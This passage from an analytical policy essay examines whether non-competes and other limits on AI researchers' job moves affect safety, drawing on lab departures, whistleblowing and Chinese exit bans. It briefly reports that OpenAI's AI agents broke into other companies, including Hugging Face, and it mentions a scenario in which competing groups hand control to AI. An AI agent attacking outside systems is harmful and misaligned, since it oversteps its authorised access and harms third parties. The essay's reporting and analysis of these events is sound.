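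Sharing therefore does better only if it makes losing less harmful to the loser faster than it helps rivals catch up. That seems plausible between American labs, which mostly compete for customers and staff and could still earn money in second place. It seems much less plausible between the United States and China, because each government fears what the other would do with the winning system.

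## How safety practice spreads when researchers move

Labs often hire one another's staff, though they rarely let rivals examine an unreleased model. Opponents of restricting job moves argue that these hires spread safety practice along with capability. If so, making a researcher wait a year before she changes labs also delays what her next employer can learn from her about safety.

Some kinds of safety knowledge depend more than others on people to spread them. A lab can publish an evaluation, such as a set of tests for whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, and anyone can then run it. It can also publish a training technique that makes models safer, though using it well takes practice. Lessons from accidents and near misses spread less easily, because they embarrass the lab and an NDA may forbid former staff to repeat them. Rules for internal review, such as who may stop a release,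 are simple to copy but achieve nothing if managers ignore them. Norms probably depend on people most. Someone who has worked where a bad test result delays a launch will expect the same at her next lab, and may object if it doesn't happen.

### Two readings of Anthropic's founding

In 2020 Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left with his sister Daniela and several other researchers, and they founded Anthropic the following year. Fortune (2025) reports that they left partly because they feared OpenAI was putting commercial success ahead of safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI's former head of super AI alignment Jan Leike joins Anthropic* reports that both siblings had led safety work at OpenAI and that their group had objected to the company's more commercial focus after Microsoft got involved in 2019.

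On the favourable reading, the founders took their standards to Anthropic, where they could set the rules. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, gives two examples. "Constitutional AI" trains a model to follow a written list of principles, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can dismiss directors who abandon its mission. Anthropic also hoped to start a "race to the top", in which rivals would have to match its precautions.

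There are some signs of such a race. In September 2026 Amodei said that Anthropic would let outside evaluators check whether it keeps its safety commitments, and in October OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. But OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies that summer, so it had reasons to do this regardless of what Anthropic did.

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought its safety practice was inadequate, so they took with them mainly a view of what a lab ought to do. They developed constitutional AI and the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic. Free movement let them try out their view, which is a real benefit, but it differs from spreading a proven method from one lab to another.

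On the unfavourable reading, they added a fast-growing competitor to the race. Anthropic's annual revenue reportedly rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures* reports that OpenAI has moved resources from exploratory research to ChatGPT as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini gained ground. It cites current and former employees who spoke to the Financial Times, though OpenAI's chief research officer denies that long-term research has lost out.

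Theory mostly supports the unfavourable reading. In Armstrong's race model, an extra team usually increases the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a newer result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that dividing an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. A new lab also starts behind, and if it succeeds, it puts another lab behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who were behind in a simulated race showed a stronger tendency to choose unsafe development, and players also took their opponent's last move into account.

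Anthropic's founding could have both improved safety and increased competitive pressure. The pressure is easier to document, but its size depends on what would have happened without Anthropic. Google and Meta would have competed with OpenAI anyway, so Anthropic somewhat intensified an existing race. A one-year cooling-off period would have delayed Anthropic's founding but would not have shown which effect was larger.

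### Four people who changed labs

Later moves involved one person at a time, which should make changes in practice easier to trace. Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems more capable than people. He resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month.

Leike said his new team would work on scalable oversight (helping people supervise work that is too difficult for them to check unaided), weak-to-strong generalisation (using a weaker model's guidance to train a stronger one), and getting AI systems to do alignment research themselves. Lazzaro thought the job sounded almost identical to Leike's old one on OpenAI's superalignment team. OpenAI never gave that team the resources it had promised and disbanded it less than a year after creating it.

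A research programme therefore seems to have moved with its leader, the clearest transfer in any of these cases. But the reports of his move describe his research plans, not any change in how Anthropic trained or tested its models.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in August 2024. He said he wanted to focus on safety research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic split over new AI law targeting catastrophic risks*. He left for Thinking Machines Lab after about six months. That gave him little time to establish any safety practice he brought with him, and no public account identifies one.

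Andrea Vallone's knowledge was more specific. She spent three years at OpenAI, where she founded the "model policy" research team and led work on how a model should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependency or mental distress. The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* reports that she now works at Anthropic under Leike. Her work had almost no precedents, so what she learned about what fails could be valuable to any lab with a chatbot.

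Vallone also helped develop rule-based rewards, according to *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic*. In this technique, a model grades answers against written rules, and the grades guide further training. If Anthropic adopted something similar, outsiders couldn't tell whether she was the reason, because OpenAI had published the method in 2024 and Anthropic was already training models on written principles.

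Dylan Scandinaro moved the other way, from Anthropic to OpenAI, which hired him in February 2026 as head of preparedness, the job of assessing whether its models could cause severe harm. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI dissolved the preparedness team that July. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* says that Scandinaro would concentrate on AI that improves itself. OpenAI denies disbanding the team, and told ETV Bharat that its leaders for each kind of risk report to the head of safety. Even if OpenAI's account is right, about five months was very little time for a newcomer to change how a large company reviews its models.

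### Spreading safety without a job move

Labs have more reason to publish safety research than capability research, because they lose less commercially when competitors copy their safety work. OpenAI, for example, has released its tests of how well people can monitor a model's reasoning. If most safety methods already spread through publication, restricting researchers' job moves does little to slow them.

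But researchers aren't completely free to publish. Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on AGI risks, and said that the communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. Labs may be least willing to publish the findings that reflect worst on their own models.

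*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes several ways for labs to share this knowledge directly. They can test each other's models, tell each other about incidents and near misses, exchange alignment methods, or pool computing power for safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic piloted joint testing in 2025. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, announced an agreement to share information, but it has published very little about how the arrangement works.

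Felstead argues that direct relationships between labs allow a "hands-on exchange of technical expertise", the part of safety practice hardest to pass on through publication. He also thinks fear of antitrust law deters labs from forming these relationships. A visit or joint project transfers less than a permanent hire, who stays to fix problems when a method fails. But visits and joint projects can reach several labs at once, and the lab that developed the method keeps its expert.

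Outsiders can also spread safety lessons between labs. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI let staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, work in its offices for six days. METR later published a report (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*), so every other lab could read it without hiring anyone.

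These channels still depend on individuals judging what they may share. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, its main technical contact with METR, and Mikita Balesni, who worked with other companies to ensure AI systems can still be monitored. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that Balesni was told he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and that he denies leaking intellectual property. OpenAI says all three broke clear rules on sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising concerns. Whoever is right, other researchers may now share less through official channels, which would make hiring more important for spreading safety practice.

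### When safety knowledge is also capability knowledge

Balesni says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. Some methods can't be shared this way, because the details that make a model safer also make it more capable.

Training on human feedback is the standard example. People choose the better of two answers from a model. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the lab trains the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and Leike, demonstrated the approach in 2017 as a way to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. Because the project was joint, the two labs could share the method without anyone changing jobs.

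The method also made language models far more useful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The RAND study of algorithmic secrets treats the same method as a capability advantage that a thief would want. If a researcher had brought it to a new lab in 2021, the same code would have improved both the lab's safety and its product.

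Other safety knowledge is easier to separate from capabilities knowledge. Neither Vallone's experience with distressed users nor a rule about who can stop a release would do much to make training cheaper. Tests fall in between, since developers can use a good measure of a model's hacking skill to make the model safer or to make it better at hacking. Any exemption for safety staff would have to deal with this overlap, and job titles would be a poor guide to it.

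### Why safer methods may not make labs safer

Even knowledge purely about safety may lead a lab to take more risk. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and colleagues analysed this in 2022 with a safety-performance trade-off model, explained in Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance*. In the model, a developer with a given state of knowledge can build a more capable system only by accepting a higher chance of disaster. A safety breakthrough lowers the risk at each level of performance, so the developer can either keep performance the same and face less risk or build a more powerful system. The second choice is called risk compensation, and competition makes it more tempting.

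Suppose each unit of performance adds 2 percentage points to the risk of disaster, so a lab that builds a system with a performance of 5 runs a 10 per cent risk. A new hire then brings a method that halves the risk per unit. If the lab keeps performance at 5, its risk falls to 5 per cent, but if it raises performance to 10, its risk stays at 10 per cent.

The result changes if the lab cannot easily raise its performance. If the highest performance anyone can achieve is 7, the lab's risk after the breakthrough is at most 7 per cent. The risk from a reckless lab already at 7 would fall from 14 per cent to 7, because the lab could not raise its performance to compensate. Modeling Cooperation therefore suggests that safety improvements may be most useful to developers who care little about safety. For developers who are already fairly careful, only a very large improvement is guaranteed to help.

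In the model, a safety insight can raise total risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice because it requires restrictive assumptions. The model also leaves out safety work that raises the limit on performance, as training on human feedback seems to have done. In that case, even the reckless lab can compensate by taking more risk.

So a safety researcher might do the most reliable good by moving to the least careful lab. But Leike, Schulman and Vallone all went to a company that advertises its caution. And *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* ("p doom" is the probability of an AI catastrophe) argues that reckless labs may reject even convincing safety research for financial reasons. Such labs may therefore be the least willing to act on a safety researcher's advice, even though they would gain the most from hiring her.

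### Draining the lab that needs them

When a researcher takes safety knowledge to a new lab, the old lab loses that researcher. According to Fortune (2024), around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August 2024, most of them within a few months. In July 2026, OpenAI said that another senior safety and policy executive would leave, after several former employees had already gone to Anthropic (Chang, 2026, *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*).

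If the people most worried about safety are the most likely to leave a careless lab, free movement concentrates careful people elsewhere and makes the careless lab even less safe. This is especially dangerous if a single lab can cause a disaster.

A restraint would keep some safety researchers in place by making it harder to leave. It is doubtful that they would achieve much there, because Leike's team lacked the resources it had been promised while he was still running it. If he had left anyway and served a year of leave, he could not have resumed his research at Anthropic until May 2025. A bar on joining rivals also does not hold people who simply want to quit, and the more cautious lab loses such people too. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reports that Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic's head of safeguards research, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter about a "world in peril".

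### How little anyone has measured

The documented cases involve a few senior people who moved between the same two companies. Reports of these moves mostly give the people's job titles and intentions, and people who change jobs have a strong incentive to describe the new one as good for safety. None of the reports compares the new lab's safety practice before and after the move.

It should be easier to compare hiring dates with the dates labs adopted a method for safety practices than for algorithmic secrets, because frontier labs publish safety reports with many of their models. Outsiders would still have difficulty observing norms and the influence of the junior engineers who build and run the tests.

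## The freedom to leave as a check on a lab

The freedom to leave may also affect how a lab behaves even when nobody leaves. A researcher who could start at a competitor next month can refuse to work on a project she thinks reckless, or argue against a release, at little risk to her career. If her managers overrule her, she can resign and say why, or found a rival, as Anthropic's founders did. Managers who know this have a reason to listen to her before they decide.

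The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving an organisation "exit" and complaining "voice", and argued that people's complaints carry more weight when they are able to leave. The threat of leaving should be strong at frontier labs, which compete for a small number of experts. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Rob Wiblin argues that criticism from staff, journalists and campaigners has achieved a lot for modest effort, partly because companies worry about keeping and hiring talent if their staff decide they are "the bad guys". Wiblin is not a neutral source, since he is calling for more such criticism.

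The threat to leave works only if another employer wants the staff and they would rather work there. It also pushes the lab towards whatever the staff want, which may not be caution.

### OpenAI in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. The board had a duty to make sure that OpenAI's technology benefited humanity, even at investors' expense. People still dispute its reasons for dismissing Altman. Fortune (2023) cites anonymous sources who said that he had clashed with Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, over how fast to commercialise AI and how to limit public harm. Altman also faced accusations of manipulation, though a law firm's investigation later cleared him, according to The Decoder.

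Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, quickly offered Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, a new subsidiary to run. OpenAI's staff then wrote to the board that they might follow the two men, and that Microsoft had promised them all jobs. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduces their demands, which were that the directors appoint two new independent directors, reinstate Altman and Brockman, and then all resign. By the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees (97 per cent) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever signed too. By Wednesday, Altman was coming back as chief executive.

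Vanham and Gordon (2023), in *The OpenAI drama could only have happened in California*, credit state law with making the revolt at OpenAI possible. California voids non-competes, so Microsoft could hire OpenAI's leaders overnight and everyone else could threaten to follow. They argue that a similar revolt at Mistral, a French AI start-up, would have failed, and note that a Chinese non-compete can bar staff from joining competitors for up to two years.

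Even with non-competes, Mistral's staff could resign together, and a company with 3 per cent of its employees left would be in trouble whatever their contracts said. At OpenAI, a non-compete would mainly have made the staff's threat to leave for Microsoft more expensive to carry out. Each person who signed the letter making that threat would have risked months out of the field, perhaps unpaid, and Microsoft could not have put them to work straight away. Garden leave would have shifted much of the cost to OpenAI, which would have owed almost its entire staff full pay during that time.

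On one view, the freedom to leave checked an OpenAI board that had used its power badly. The directors removed a popular chief executive without persuading staff that they had good reason. Nearly all the staff then signed a letter saying the board was incapable of overseeing the company. According to the letter, the directors had also told OpenAI's leaders that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

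The opposite view is that the staff used their freedom to leave to defeat the one body whose job was to restrain the company. The remark about the mission is less absurd coming from a non-profit board than from an ordinary one. If the directors thought OpenAI was becoming dangerous, closing it could have been the right decision. But the staff could have taken their know-how to Microsoft and continued there with no non-profit board above them, so the directors' power to close OpenAI gave them little control over the work.

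The number of signatures does not show which view is right. Many employees held equity whose value depended on OpenAI's survival, and some may have signed because nearly all their colleagues had. Leopold Aschenbrenner says he refused to sign, and OpenAI later fired him. Zvi summarises his account in *OpenAI #8* but warns that it is only one side. By May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike had left, and The Decoder reported that OpenAI's safety teams were losing confidence in Altman.

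The freedom to leave gives power to the majority of a lab's staff and to any company rich enough to hire them. A non-compete would give more power to whoever runs the lab. At OpenAI in 2023, that was an unusual board that was supposed to put the company's mission ahead of profit. At a more conventional company, it would be executives with investors to satisfy, and a non-compete would protect them from staff who might threaten to leave over their decisions.

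### The price of criticising OpenAI

OpenAI's staff could leave for Microsoft, but they were less free to talk about OpenAI afterwards. From at least 2017, the company asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on LessWrong. People who refused could lose their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which was often worth millions of dollars, or the right to sell it. One former employee said the threat to equity applied only to people employed after 2019, when OpenAI was no longer purely a non-profit.

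The agreement also barred people from revealing that it existed, so outsiders could not tell whether a former employee who stayed silent had no complaints or had promised not to voice them. More than 500 people might have signed, according to an estimate in the post. Its list of possible signatories included senior staff at the British and American governments' AI safety institutes, whose work might require them to judge OpenAI.

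Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign the agreement, putting nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI backed down after press coverage began in May 2024. OpenAI then emailed former employees, either releasing them from the ban on criticism or saying it would not enforce the agreement. When the LessWrong post appeared, only five former employees had publicly confirmed their release. One of them explained that the email had lifted the ban on criticism but not the ban on mentioning the agreement, so they needed OpenAI's permission to announce the release.

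It is harder to say how much OpenAI's agreement suppressed criticism. Beth Barnes, then head of research at METR, had signed it, but wrote that fear of a financial penalty never affected her decisions. She thought ordinary confidentiality agreements did more to suppress criticism, because they cover anything a person saw inside the lab. She also mentioned a lab's informal powers, such as making life harder for a critic's friends who still work there.

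The agreement also referred to "non-competition" obligations, although California would void almost any such term. One commenter on the post supported contracts that stop insights about capabilities from spreading, but opposed contracts that forbid criticism. A lab can write these two kinds of contract separately, but a non-compete may discourage criticism without mentioning it.

### How a non-compete affects a whistleblower

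A researcher who criticises her lab may have to leave it, and a non-compete bars her from the jobs that would pay her most. If she earns $1 million a year and can join a rival after a month, leaving costs her about $83,000 in lost pay. Under a year-long unpaid non-compete, she would lose $1 million if she found no other work, about half of what Kokotajlo stood to lose.

Garden leave, which Google DeepMind has used, avoids most of that loss. But she remains the lab's employee throughout, so she still owes it duties and depends on it for her salary. If she published an article that her managers considered disloyal, they could dispute her pay. A long paid wait may be a stronger deterrent than a short unpaid one for someone who wants to speak soon after leaving.

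A restriction on job moves is worse for a researcher if the lab can waive it. Managers could release people who leave quietly and hold critics to the full term, without putting a ban on criticism in writing. OpenAI's exit terms worked in much the same way, except that departing employees risked losing shares instead of months of their careers. If the law set a cooling-off period that managers could not shorten, they could not use it to threaten critics.

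A restraint only on moves between frontier labs would also leave her some good options, such as a university, a regulator or an evaluator like METR, all of which value people who know how labs work. But they usually can't match a frontier lab's pay, and they couldn't hire hundreds of people who threatened to leave together.

### What legal protection can replace

Staff might have less need to threaten to leave if the law protected people who reported dangers. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). They also argued that, without government oversight, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold the companies accountable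 (Daring Fireball, *Open Letter From AI Researchers*, 2024). Sayidali and colleagues explain that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because these laws protect people who report illegal acts, and the risks the employees feared were not yet illegal.

A bill before the US Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would close part of this gap. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect current and former staff and contractors from retaliation for reporting a security weakness, a breach of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. This last category could include conduct that breaks no law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in September 2026, but it was still pending in November. California's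 AI safety law already protects whistleblowers, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025).

Changing jobs does not free a researcher to reveal what she saw, but a well-written law could. If she moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, her NDA still binds her. Barnes thought this kind of confidentiality suppressed more criticism than OpenAI's special exit terms did.

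But laws against retaliation depend on proof. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation.

OpenAI's later firing of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang raises the same problem. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, describes security staff asking to see their phones. Some of the three had used disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom the company suspected of leaking details of its model designs. Greenblatt denies leaking anything, and all three deny sharing confidential information. OpenAI denies that it fired them for raising concerns but gave few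 details of its reasons, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Even with the federal bill in force, a court might take years to decide whose account was true. The bill might not have covered the three, since the dispute concerned their contact with outside researchers, not a report to the government. In California they could at least look for work at another lab straight away. A non-compete that also bound dismissed staff would have kept them out of every frontier lab until it expired. Korbak says former colleagues are already afraid to raise safety concerns, and such a clause would give them another reason to be afraid.

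Legal protection is therefore the better substitute when someone can document a serious danger. It would do little for a researcher who thinks a test was too easy or who doesn't want to work on a lawful project. In these everyday disagreements, her only leverage may be her ability to work elsewhere.

### Resignations in 2025 and 2026

Former staff may have helped change OpenAI's plans in 2025. Fortune reports that a group of them asked state attorneys general to block the company's conversion into a for-profit, which needed approval in California and Delaware. That May, OpenAI announced that its non-profit would keep control. Nobel laureates, charities and Elon Musk had also opposed the conversion, so the former employees were not the only source of pressure. But under the exit terms that OpenAI dropped in 2024, some of them might have risked their equity by signing the request.

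Resignations over safety and ethics became more frequent in 2026. In one week that February, at least four senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI left publicly, according to Tech Brew (2026). One of them, Zoë Hitzig, left OpenAI over advertising in ChatGPT, but only after the roll-out had begun. Mrinank Sharma's letter about leaving Anthropic covered bioterrorism and a series of other crises, according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*. Anthropic's managers would have found it hard to know what he wanted them to change.

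At Google DeepMind, Alex Turner objected to a deal with the Pentagon that he said lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026), he got more than 250 employees to support a petition and sent the leadership a 25-page alternative before announcing his resignation in July. Google says it still opposes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but Turner says these commitments are not binding. The petition was much weaker than the 2023 letter at OpenAI, where nearly all the employees threatened to leave and had somewhere else to work.

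Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September is the one most likely to have changed a lab's conduct. Coxon had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two senior Anthropic researchers publicly backed some of his claims while keeping their jobs. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's post. Within days, Dario Amodei and Altman endorsed slowing frontier development, and Anthropic later agreed to give METR's staff access much like an employee's.

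Coxon probably sped up a change that was already under way rather than causing most of it. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, more than 1,300 lab employees had asked for tools to slow AI development, and METR had just published its investigation. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for voluntary slowing the day before Coxon's post, by Nolan's dating. OpenAI had begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August, so endorsing a slower pace did not mean it had stopped building.

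His explanation of why people stay also suggests that the freedom to leave is a limited check on a lab. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but feel "locked in a race to get there first", because they expect every rival to be less responsible. Someone who believes this won't leave for a rival when Anthropic lowers its standards, since she expects the rival's to be lower still. Anthropic's Californian staff were free to go anywhere, but the company still dropped its pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, as The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) notes.

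Companies may also respond to criticism by breaking up the critics' teams. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern at several technology firms in which employees speak out and the company then dissolves their team and declares its work to be everyone's responsibility. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit in October 2026 and argued in The Atlantic that labs should be run like nuclear plants. It is too early to know whether his departure will change anything.

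Criticism sometimes changes a lab's position without anyone resigning. Wiblin describes a draft federal law that Anthropic promoted privately. Under the draft, only the commerce secretary could ask a court to halt a dangerous training run. After fierce objections online, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws, but Wiblin reads the promised changes as still leaving states no power to halt training.

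A non-compete would not have stopped Hitzig, Sharma, Turner, Coxon or Robinson from resigning and speaking out, since none of them needed a job at a rival to do either. Zvi's *AI #195* notes that Coxon pledged in November to donate his equity, so he seems to have kept at least some of it and could apparently afford to be outspoken. These resignations are therefore weak evidence against restricting job moves. The stronger objection concerns researchers who never resigned because their managers gave way first, but outsiders have almost no way to count them.

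### Whether restraints entrench the leading lab

Free movement may also check a lab from outside, by keeping it from becoming the only provider of the most capable AI. Staff who leave help its competitors catch up or start rival companies themselves. Vanham and Gordon write that non-competes make business more orderly but also lead to "more static competition". In frontier AI, static competition could let one company set the terms on which everyone else uses the technology.

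In the delay model, a year's leave would roughly double a seven-week lead if half the spread happened through hiring. But the restraint would also protect the secrets of the lab in second place, so the leader would gain most if it had many more secrets than its rivals.

Restricting job moves would hurt new labs more, because they have to hire nearly all their staff from other employers. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, recruited many of its first staff from OpenAI. Free movement can also hurt a new lab. Fortune (2026) reports that Google and Meta offer researchers large stock option grants that they can cash in sooner, sometimes within months, while a young lab's options look riskier. A restraint could have slowed later departures from Thinking Machines, but it would first have delayed the hiring that got the company started.

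However, most of the race models suggest that competition between many labs has dangers of its own. In Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, an August 2026 podcast interview, Zvi Mowshowitz describes a choice between two bad outcomes. If one group controls the most powerful AI, it can accept some inefficiency and keep some decisions for people, but a few individuals then hold enormous power. If many groups compete, each has to hand more decisions to AI systems to keep up, until nobody is in control. He thinks people tend to guard against whichever danger they understand better and overlook the other.

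Someone who fears uncontrolled competition more than concentrated power might therefore accept a stronger leading lab. A commenter on the LessWrong post about OpenAI took this to its extreme, asking whether the ideal would be a single company that hired every capable AI researcher, bound them all with non-competes, and then closed every department except legal. That company would slow AI down only because it would build nothing, whereas a real leading lab would use its researchers to build the next model.

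If job moves were restricted, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta would still be racing, with somewhat firmer leads and staff who found it harder to leave. So the restriction would not produce the single, unhurried developer that Mowshowitz describes either. The public would suffer some of the harm of concentrated power without its main benefit, a leader secure enough to slow down.

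## Government limits on where AI researchers may go

Some governments already restrict AI researchers directly rather than through their employment contracts. China controls whether certain researchers may leave the country. The United States controls what foreign staff may see inside its labs, and in June 2026 it cut some of them off from their own employer's best models for 18 days. China wants to catch up with the United States, which wants to stay ahead, so both policies aim to control which country holds the knowledge rather than to slow AI down.

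### China's travel controls

The table lists the main Chinese measures since 2025. Only the exit rules of September 2026 are a published regulation. The other rows are based on press reports, and the two on travel approval rely on anonymous sources.

| Measure | Who it covers | What it requires | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice against US travel, 2025 | Top AI founders and researchers | Avoid visiting the US, with no outright ban | Press report |
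| Exit bans in the Manus case, 2026 | Two of the company's founders | Stay in China during an investigation | Press report |
| Travel approval, reported May 2026 | Selected staff of private AI firms | Official approval before going abroad | Unnamed sources |
| Exit rules, in force 15 September 2026 | Citizens who break certain laws, including export controls | Stay in China once officials impose a ban | Published regulation |
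| Family travel approval, reported late September 2026 | Spouses and children of some AI and chip executives | Official approval, even for short trips | Unnamed sources |

Beijing has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state firms. In 2026 it extended these restrictions to staff at private AI companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report published in The Straits Times. Officials choose people by how important they think each one is to the country, regardless of rank or employer. Some AI engineers already had to report foreign trips, but those under the new restrictions need permission to travel. Bloomberg could not establish how many people are affected, and neither the companies nor the industry ministry responded to its questions.

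An exit ban can stop the founders of a company that has moved abroad, but only if they are in China at the time. The AI start-up Manus, for example, began in China and moved to Singapore, and Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion. China blocked the deal in April 2026 (ABC News, *China can block citizens from leaving over national security*, 2026). The Financial Times reported that the authorities barred two of the founders from leaving China while they investigated.

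The family rule may be meant to deal with that limit. A founder on an approved trip could decide not to come back, but she is less likely to if her husband and children need permission to join her. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reports that officials had told several people about the requirement and that more names would follow. It was unclear whether the rule covered the families of everyone on the earlier list. The May and September reports agree, but both come from Bloomberg and possibly from the same sources, so they are not fully independent.

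### What the published exit rules allow

Premier Li Qiang signed the new exit rules, which Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) announced on 31 July. Mok's *State Council, Regulations for the Control of Entry and Exit* (2026) dates them to 22 July, so both dates appear in accounts of the rules.

Article 4 matters most to AI researchers. It lets the commerce ministry and other central departments stop a citizen from leaving the country if she has broken export-control or technology-trade rules in ways that "may endanger" industrial or technological security (*Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, Sinocism translation, 2026). The article sets bans of six months to three years for other offences, such as illegal border crossing, but no length for technology cases, so a researcher could not count on the restriction ending after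 a year, as she could under a non-compete.

A second ground could affect Chinese citizens who work at American labs. If one of them commits an offence abroad that endangers China's national security, officials can bar her from leaving the country for up to three years after she returns. HRIC (2026), a newsletter from Human Rights in China, notes that a provincial government may make this decision once an embassy or consulate has verified what she did. Even a small risk of such a ban might deter researchers in the United States from visiting family in China.

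The published rules punish conduct. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, read them to mean that officials cannot keep someone in China solely because of her job or employer. The travel approvals that Bloomberg describes lack this limit and apply even to people who have broken no rule. If those reports are accurate, the most restrictive control on China's AI researchers is not in the published rules.

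The offences also cover a wide range of conduct. Song and Guan advise companies to consider whether remote access, cloud storage or even a conversation could count as sending controlled technology abroad. They recommend a legal review before an employee joins an overseas competitor, but not before an engineer moves from Alibaba to DeepSeek.

A Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times (2026) says that the words "may endanger" let the authorities act before any harm occurs. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told the news agency AFP that the terms are vague and that only actual cases will show outsiders how China applies them (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)). China's internet regulator says the rules target people involved in illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary travellers.

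Under Article 6, the authority that imposes a ban must give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the ban. It may withhold this notice if giving it could affect national security. Officials could easily make that claim in a case about advanced AI, and the researcher might then not learn of the ban until she is at the airport.

Two other measures add to the possible offences. Since 1 July 2026, Chinese companies investing abroad have been barred from passing on restricted technology by posting technical staff overseas or training people there, according to investingLive's *China tightens outbound investment rules to curb technology and data transfers* (2026). In October, the commerce ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its export-control list. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the draft covers core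 technology for models trained on sensitive data that either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. Comments were due by 15 November, according to RTTNews' *China Proposes Export Controls On 23 AI Technologies Amid U.S. Tech Rivalry* (2026). If the ministry adopts the draft, more kinds of disclosure could lead to an exit ban.

The draft exempts open-source technology that is already public. Officials could therefore keep a researcher in China even though anyone can download the model she built. The restriction could still protect useful knowledge, because she knows which experiments failed and how the team kept the training run stable, and others can't learn this from the finished model.

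### Deemed exports and the order to Anthropic

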